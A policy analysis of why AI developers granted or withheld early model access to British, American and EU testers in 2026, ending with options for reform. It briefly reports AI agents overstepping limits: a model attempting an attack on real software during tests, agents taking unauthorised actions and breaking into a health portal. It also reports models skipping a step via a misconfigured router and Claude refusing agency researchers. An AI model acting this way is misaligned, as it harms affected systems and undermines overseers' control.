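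Anthropic had a more specific reason to worry about the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real software during AISI's tests in July. Washington reportedly dropped its objection to British testing soon after AISI had tightened its security, which fits the explanation that security was the problem, but most of the other evidence doesn't. TNW reported that AISI's testers had caught both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. Kelly reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the MP Liam Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. If the problem had been AISI's security, Anthropic would have had no reason to refuse everyone else abroad.

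### What a company gets in return

A developer can use a government's tests to defend or advertise its model. When the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, Anthropic responded that it had consulted various governments about the models' security before release, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. This defense did not stop the order, but it made it harder to portray the company as reckless.

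Such tests can also help a company in countries that took no part in them. In May, Raconteur cited AISI's results for GPT-5.5 as a sign that OpenAI's model would protect European institutions about as well as Mythos. OpenAI could therefore point to British government test results while it was trying to win over the EU.

It is harder to show that developers give access in return for contracts, and there is no public evidence that any developer has offered early access as part of a sale. Anthropic signed an agreement on AI in public services with the British government in 2025, which might have made it more eager to please British officials. But it also signed one with Rwanda, and no testing arrangement followed.

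A company's desire for goodwill can explain either giving or refusing access after the fact, so it doesn't help predict the decision. If Anthropic gives Britain a model, one can say it wanted British goodwill, and if it refuses, that it wanted American goodwill more. The explanation is more useful when one can see what a company hoped to get and from whom, as with OpenAI's offer to Brussels while Anthropic was still refusing.

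Companies also cooperate voluntarily because a government could impose stricter rules, a threat political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". In May, people at leading AI companies told Axios they were cooperating with the White House's plans for testing. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps" and also wanted its help getting defensive tools to the people who needed them.

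The companies seem to have benefited from their efforts. According to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, lobbying reportedly cut the voluntary review period in President Trump's June order from 90 days to 30. Chatham House also noted that two of the most powerful American technology companies were about to sell shares to the public. An AI developer in that position would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with a government that could shut off its main product with little warning.

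Fear of regulation can't be the whole explanation. President Trump rescinded President Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 and his administration was hostile to new rules, yet OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the American institute and gave the British one deeper access than before. The companies probably found the institutes' testing useful.

### Washington's part

The US government can influence a developer without asking it for anything, because the company knows what officials could do. This general pressure should affect OpenAI and Anthropic in much the same way, but officials can also make a specific request about one model and not another.

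The first reports of specific objections date from the spring. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says security concerns led the administration to oppose Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. Anthropic added about 150 on 2 June, so officials must have relented or failed to persuade it.

Mint went further, reporting that the United States was said to oppose sharing Mythos with any foreign government because it wanted to keep its lead in AI. That can't have been a firm rule, since Britain already had the model and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had promised it to Japan's government in mid-May. Officials may have wanted to decide case by case, or different parts of the administration may have disagreed.

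The export order of 12 June then held up ENISA's access. On 1 July, a day after Washington lifted the order, the Commission said Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The most direct evidence is that the White House's cyber office, ONCD, asked both companies to let American officials test new models before AISI did. *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's story, says the request made the companies choose between refusing AISI and annoying the White House.

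OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices within days of each other at the start of that month. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get access to Mythos 5.1. This could be because ONCD approached Anthropic first, or because American testers had already finished with Astra. Anthropic also had more reason to be careful than OpenAI, since the commerce secretary could reimpose the June order.

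The two models may also have been treated differently because they were going to different customers. OpenAI was about to sell Astra widely, so keeping it from British officials would have given the United States a lead of only a few days. Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so giving it to AISI would have made Britain the only exception.

### Testing the explanations against five cases

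In the table, "fits" means the explanation would have predicted the event, and "against" means it would have predicted something else.

| Explanation | April: AISI has Mythos Preview, Brussels does not | May: OpenAI offers Brussels a cyber model | September: ENISA gets Mythos 5 | September: AISI does not get Mythos 5.1 | AISI gets GPT-6 Astra before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's skill and speed | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Fits |
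| Tester's secret knowledge | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Fits |
| Tester's computing capacity | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Fits |
| Avoiding a regulator that can fine | Fits | Against | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Fear of leaks | Fits | Against | Fits, given the long talks | Fits | Against |
| Contracts, goodwill and publicity | Neutral | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Washington's general power | Neutral | Neutral | Fits the delay | Fits | Against |
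| A direct request from Washington | Neutral | Neutral | Fits the delay | Depends on its date | Depends on its date |

None of the explanations fits all five cases. If the AI Office's inexperience had been decisive, for example, OpenAI would presumably have refused the Commission too. Skill, secret knowledge and computing capacity have identical rows in the table, so these cases can't show which of them matters. The other evidence favours skill, since AISI's reports were useful to developers and testing doesn't need much computing power.

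The table slightly understates how much skill matters, because it treats all kinds of access as the same. OpenAI's offer in May and ENISA's access in September were both meant mainly for defence, and other organisations already had the models. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA had also received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. An agency can use such tools to look for flaws without being able to judge whether the developer has assessed its model properly.

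If we set those two cases aside, the institutes' skill explains the rest except Mythos 5.1, which pressure from Washington can explain. The most plausible combination of explanations is that developers let capable institutes test their models unless the US government objects, and give defensive access more widely, partly to gain goodwill. But this test is fairly loose, because with eight explanations and only five cases, some combination was bound to fit, and all five cases come from the same two companies within six months.

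The most important missing fact is the date of ONCD's request. The request can explain either of the last two cases only if it came before 1 September. If it did, and it covered both companies, AISI's early access to Astra would mean that American testers had finished testing that model or that OpenAI ignored the request.

### How the likely reasons changed

In 2023, goodwill was probably the main reason AI companies promised Britain access. Rishi Sunak was courting them, and they may also have hoped that cooperating would keep regulation away. They can't have chosen his taskforce for its skill, because it had almost no record of testing. By 2024, governments' secret knowledge mattered too, but mainly for the NNSA's tests of nuclear risks from AI models.

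Skill at testing is the explanation that best fits developers' choices in 2025, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both gave AISI prototypes of their safeguards and used what its testers found. But Google didn't give AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro until after release, even though AISI was just as skilled at the time. A good testing record evidently gives developers a reason to share their models but doesn't ensure that they will.

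Britain's skill still explains why it was ahead in April and May 2026, and Anthropic may also have wanted to keep Mythos away from a future regulator. OpenAI's offer to Brussels looks more like an attempt to win goodwill while Anthropic was unpopular there. By late May, Anthropic was apparently telling the Commission to ask Washington.

US government influence best explains most of what happened to Anthropic's models abroad from June to October. The government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 outright, and its pressure is the most likely reason that no foreign organisation had Mythos 5.1. Its influence explains less about OpenAI, which still gave AISI and ENISA access to Astra. Since the October reversal, there has been too little evidence to tell whether Anthropic is still following the US government's wishes, is holding back for its own reasons, or has quietly resumed sharing.

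### Documents that could settle it

The companies and governments involved could answer most of the remaining questions with a few documents:

- **ONCD's request to the two companies.** Its date, and the models it named, would show whether it could have caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.
- **The dates of American tests of Astra and Mythos 5.1.** If American testers had finished with Astra before AISI received it, OpenAI may have been following the same rule as Anthropic.
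- **Anthropic's full commitments to the Commerce Department in June.** A clause about foreign governments would suggest that the company had given up some of its freedom to choose.
- **Anthropic's internal discussion of whom to approach before the April launch.** Legal advice about the AI Act would support the idea that it was avoiding a regulator, while a comparison of testing teams would support skill.
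- **Drafts of the agreement with ENISA.** These would show whether the long delay was about leaks from Europe, Anthropic's access to European data, or permission from Washington.
- **Any review by Anthropic of AISI's security after the July incident.** If the company had decided before September that AISI wasn't safe enough, fear of leaks would deserve more weight.

It may be possible to learn some of this without a leak. Developers' replies to the AI Office's August questions might already cover AISI's access. A British parliamentary committee could ask AISI when it requested access to Mythos 5.1 and what Anthropic replied.

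## Should the home government see a model before others?

In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to test new models before Britain did because, it said, American systems had to be secure first. A model that finds software flaws gives its users time to repair them. Governments answer to their own voters for the power grid, banks and hospitals, so they naturally want that time for themselves.

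Giving the home government access first also limits how many people can leak or lose a model. Each additional organisation with access adds passwords that could be stolen and staff who might misuse them. But keeping allied testers out helps only if they are a weak point, and they may not be. Butcher reported that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, thinks the leading AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, such a country could take the weights from the developer and would have little need to steal a login from AISI.

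Another argument for the home government going first is that it has the legal power to restrict who gets a model, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls in June. If ten governments tested the same model and disagreed, it would be unclear whose opinion counted. This is a good reason for the home government to make the final decision, but it could still let its allies test the model at the same time.

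American officials also worry that a foreign intelligence service could use a model to attack. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. British officials have similar fears. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and said China was probably best equipped to carry one out. These fears are a strong reason to be careful about who gets to use a model, but a much weaker reason to make AISI wait, since a British government institute is unlikely to pass a model to Beijing.

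### The case for letting allies in at once

Britain and the United States run much of the same software, so they share many of the same flaws, and allies also need time to fix them. AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. An attack on a British bank can quickly become a problem for the American banks that trade with it. The same argument applies to countries in the Global South, most of which waited longer for access.

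A second tester may also notice things that the first one missed. When AISI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network, it saw them carry out "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen a model do before. An American tester would have needed a test of similar difficulty to find this. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models skip a step. A second institute that built its own version of the test would probably not make the same error.

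One objection is that the first government to see a model might use the security flaws it finds instead of repairing them. The NSA both secures American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw is useful for spying only until someone repairs it. An agency with a month's head start would therefore have a reason to report some flaws late, or not at all. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this with a flaw found by an unreleased model, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

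### A 30-day head start, day by day

A simple example makes it easier to see who gains and who loses. All the numbers in it are invented. Two friendly countries, Home and Ally, want to repair their software before criminals attack it:

- Home starts using a new model on day 0 and Ally starts on day 30.
- Each country needs 30 days to repair the software that only it uses, such as a national payment system.
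- In software that both countries use, such as a web browser, the model finds a serious flaw after five days of searching. Once someone reports the flaw, the browser's maker takes 20 days to publish an update, and users take another 15 to install it.
- Criminals can work out the flaw from the update in three days. Without an update to study, they have to wait until day 45, when they get a similar model of their own.

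| Situation | When Home is at risk | When Ally is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Own software, Home starts 30 days early | Never | Days 45–60 |
| Own software, both start on day 0 | Never | Never |
| Own software, both start on day 0, model leaks to criminals on day 10 | Days 10–30 | Days 10–30 |
| Shared software, Home starts early and reports the flaw at once | Days 28–40 | Days 28–40 |
| Shared software, Home starts early and keeps the flaw secret | Days 45–70 | Days 5–70 |

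The first two rows show that Home benefits from starting early, but not from Ally starting late. Making Ally wait puts Ally at risk for 15 days and doesn't help Home unless it prevents a leak.

If making Ally wait does prevent a leak, the better choice depends on how likely the leak was. A leak on day 10 would put each country at risk for 20 days, or 40 in total, whereas making Ally wait adds 15. Starting together therefore means fewer expected days at risk if the chance of a leak is below 37.5% (15/40). But if Home counts only its own days, it should make Ally wait even if the chance is 1%, so the two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do.

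When both countries use the same software, Ally loses less by waiting, because both depend on the same update. Home's one advantage is that it knows about the flaw from day 5 and can switch off the affected part of the browser. Home could give Ally the same advantage by describing the flaw on day 5, without sharing the model.

In the last row, Home's spies can use the flaw against Ally from day 5, and criminals can use it against both countries from day 45. Home's companies are at risk too, because their government hasn't told them about the flaw. The danger ends on day 70 only because Ally gets the model on day 30, finds the flaw on day 35 and reports it. If Ally never got the model, the flaw could stay secret much longer.

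Day 45 may be too pessimistic. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, which would give both countries in the example time to finish their repairs. But thieves or a rival developer could be quicker, and real repairs can be slow, as they were after the Mythos announcement. For a country's own software, at least, a 30-day delay can't add more than 30 days of risk.

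### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The home government's seeing a model first is more useful to other countries if they can trust that government, and two events in 2026 gave them reasons to doubt it.

The Pentagon used two separate laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, during a dispute over military uses of Claude. The label more often goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* noted in March that no Chinese AI company had received equivalent treatment, although several federal agencies had banned DeepSeek.

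The courts reached different results under the two laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California threw out the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, and called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, which covers manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, on this reading, the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. The court also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but called this a harmless error.

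The appeals court relied partly on Claude's behavior. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the second law also requires malicious intent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

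Neither case was about a safety test. But under the June executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered", and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court.

There is no public evidence that the dispute between Anthropic and the US government changed a test result, and there is some evidence that testers ignored it. The NSA used Mythos despite the designation. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the safeguards on a model that their own department had put under export controls. But if an American agency announced that an Anthropic model was dangerous, an allied government would have to wonder whether the finding came from testing or from the dispute.

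The ruling may also make developers less willing to share early models with the government. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If officials receive an early model with strict limits on military use, those limits could become evidence for using the law against the developer.

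### Four days at CAISI

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. He lost it four days later because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Washington Post.

The department gave a different account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that, while he was still completing the paperwork to join, the department had decided to go in another direction. The department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, Fall resigned within about three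 months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

It is reasonable to worry about a director judging his former employer. The usual remedies are to sell the shares, which Burns had already given up, and to let someone else handle decisions about the company. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, but none of these accounts mentions concern about that. If the Post is right, officials seem to have worried less about conflicts of interest in general than about one company they were fighting with.

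Whoever is right about the reason, the administration could replace the head of its testing centre within days. CAISI has no permanent legal status that might protect its director. Nobody has reported that Fall or his staff softened a result to please the White House, but a director who remembers what happened to Burns might hesitate to publish one it would dislike.

AISI is part of a ministry, so it isn't fully independent either. In Britain, though, the complaint has been that officials are too close to Anthropic. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked how the government had assessed conflicts of interest before letting Matt Clifford stay on as chair of ARIA, a state research funding agency, while he took a senior job at Anthropic. The case is only loosely comparable because ARIA doesn't test models for the government.

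A rule against hiring anyone with such ties would leave few candidates who know how to test a frontier model. A second institute is probably a better protection. The British government may have its own disputes and close relationships with AI companies, but they are unlikely to be the same as the US government's.

### Sharing with a rival

The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They agreed to it in the same week that Politico reported the White House's request about British testers.

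On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He is not reported to have offered China any models.

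The United States made Britain, an ally, wait for access to the models themselves while opening talks with China, a rival, but it was offering China only methods and warnings. Sharing those gives away fairly little. Americans also benefit if Chinese developers test their open-weight models properly, because anyone, including people in America, can download them. The risk is that sharing a detailed test could reveal what American officials look for, and a developer could then train a model to hide it. General advice about how to run a test carries much less of that risk, and AISI and other institutes already publish a lot of it.

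The warning channel could be more valuable. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, as OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian health portal, Chinese officials might well mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent a dangerous mistake. But the US government can only warn China about incidents it knows about, and developers don't always notice what their agents have done.

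### Five ways to change the order

Parliament could require developers to give AISI their models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws covering testing, auditing and independent evaluators in a November essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But the British government has set no timetable for an AI bill and wants to agree on international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

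The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* objects to making AISI a regulator because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. OpenAI might have been slower to show AISI its unreleased safeguards in 2025 if AISI could have fined the company over its findings. Parliament could avoid this problem by giving the legal power to another body and leaving AISI to run the tests. The bigger objection is that a British law can do little about a model that a company keeps in America at Washington's request.

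Allies can test a model simultaneously, as the British and American institutes did with two models in 2024, and other countries might like to join them. After AISI published its Mythos results in April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In November the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation to test new models.

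The main objection is security, since the group would be only as safe as its least careful member. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real software during July tests by AISI, which is probably the most experienced institute. Starting with two or three countries would limit the risk but leave most governments where they are now.

Under mutual recognition of results, one institute would test a model and the others would accept its findings, as long as it followed an agreed method. A developer would support one team of testers instead of ten, and fewer people would have access to the model. The international network of institutes could be a starting point. Its members have practised running the same tests, although they found that small differences in method could change the results.

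Mutual recognition would make every partner depend on the first tester. For most frontier models this would be CAISI, so allies would have to accept the findings of a centre that often doesn't publish its results and whose director the White House can remove. It would also formalize the current habit of letting the US government see models first. Mutual recognition would work better if partners could see the full results and repeat some of the tests.

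**Private evaluators inside the laboratories.** OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside organisations, and will give them some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
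- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

This is deeper access than most governments have ever had, and it comes early enough to change a model. It may also be less vulnerable to disputes between governments. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulation pact that AI companies signed in September. The company was also under pressure because of its agents' break-ins.

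The main objection is that OpenAI chose the evaluators and decided what each could see. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish its findings. Private evaluators also lack the classified knowledge needed for nuclear testing, and they have no duty to warn a foreign ministry about a flaw in its systems. Their published reports could help governments without access, but probably not before a model's release.

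**Common standards through the G20.** Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit a year later. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
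- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI was due to publish draft standards before the G20 met in Miami. The G20 is broader than a group of close allies. It includes India, Brazil and the African Union, which would therefore help to write the rules, and China, whose open-weight models would fall outside any Western agreement.

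President Trump is the main obstacle to a G20 agreement. He told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). America's allies had called for global cooperation on safety standards at the G7 summit in June, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Three months later, the White House was asking developers to keep their newest models from Britain. A G20 agreement without the United States would leave out the home government of most frontier developers.

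The timetable is another problem, because the summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027 and developers now replace their models within months. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The published principles also don't specify who the "independent experts" would be or when they would see a model, so the United States could sign up to all four, name CAISI as its expert and carry on testing first.
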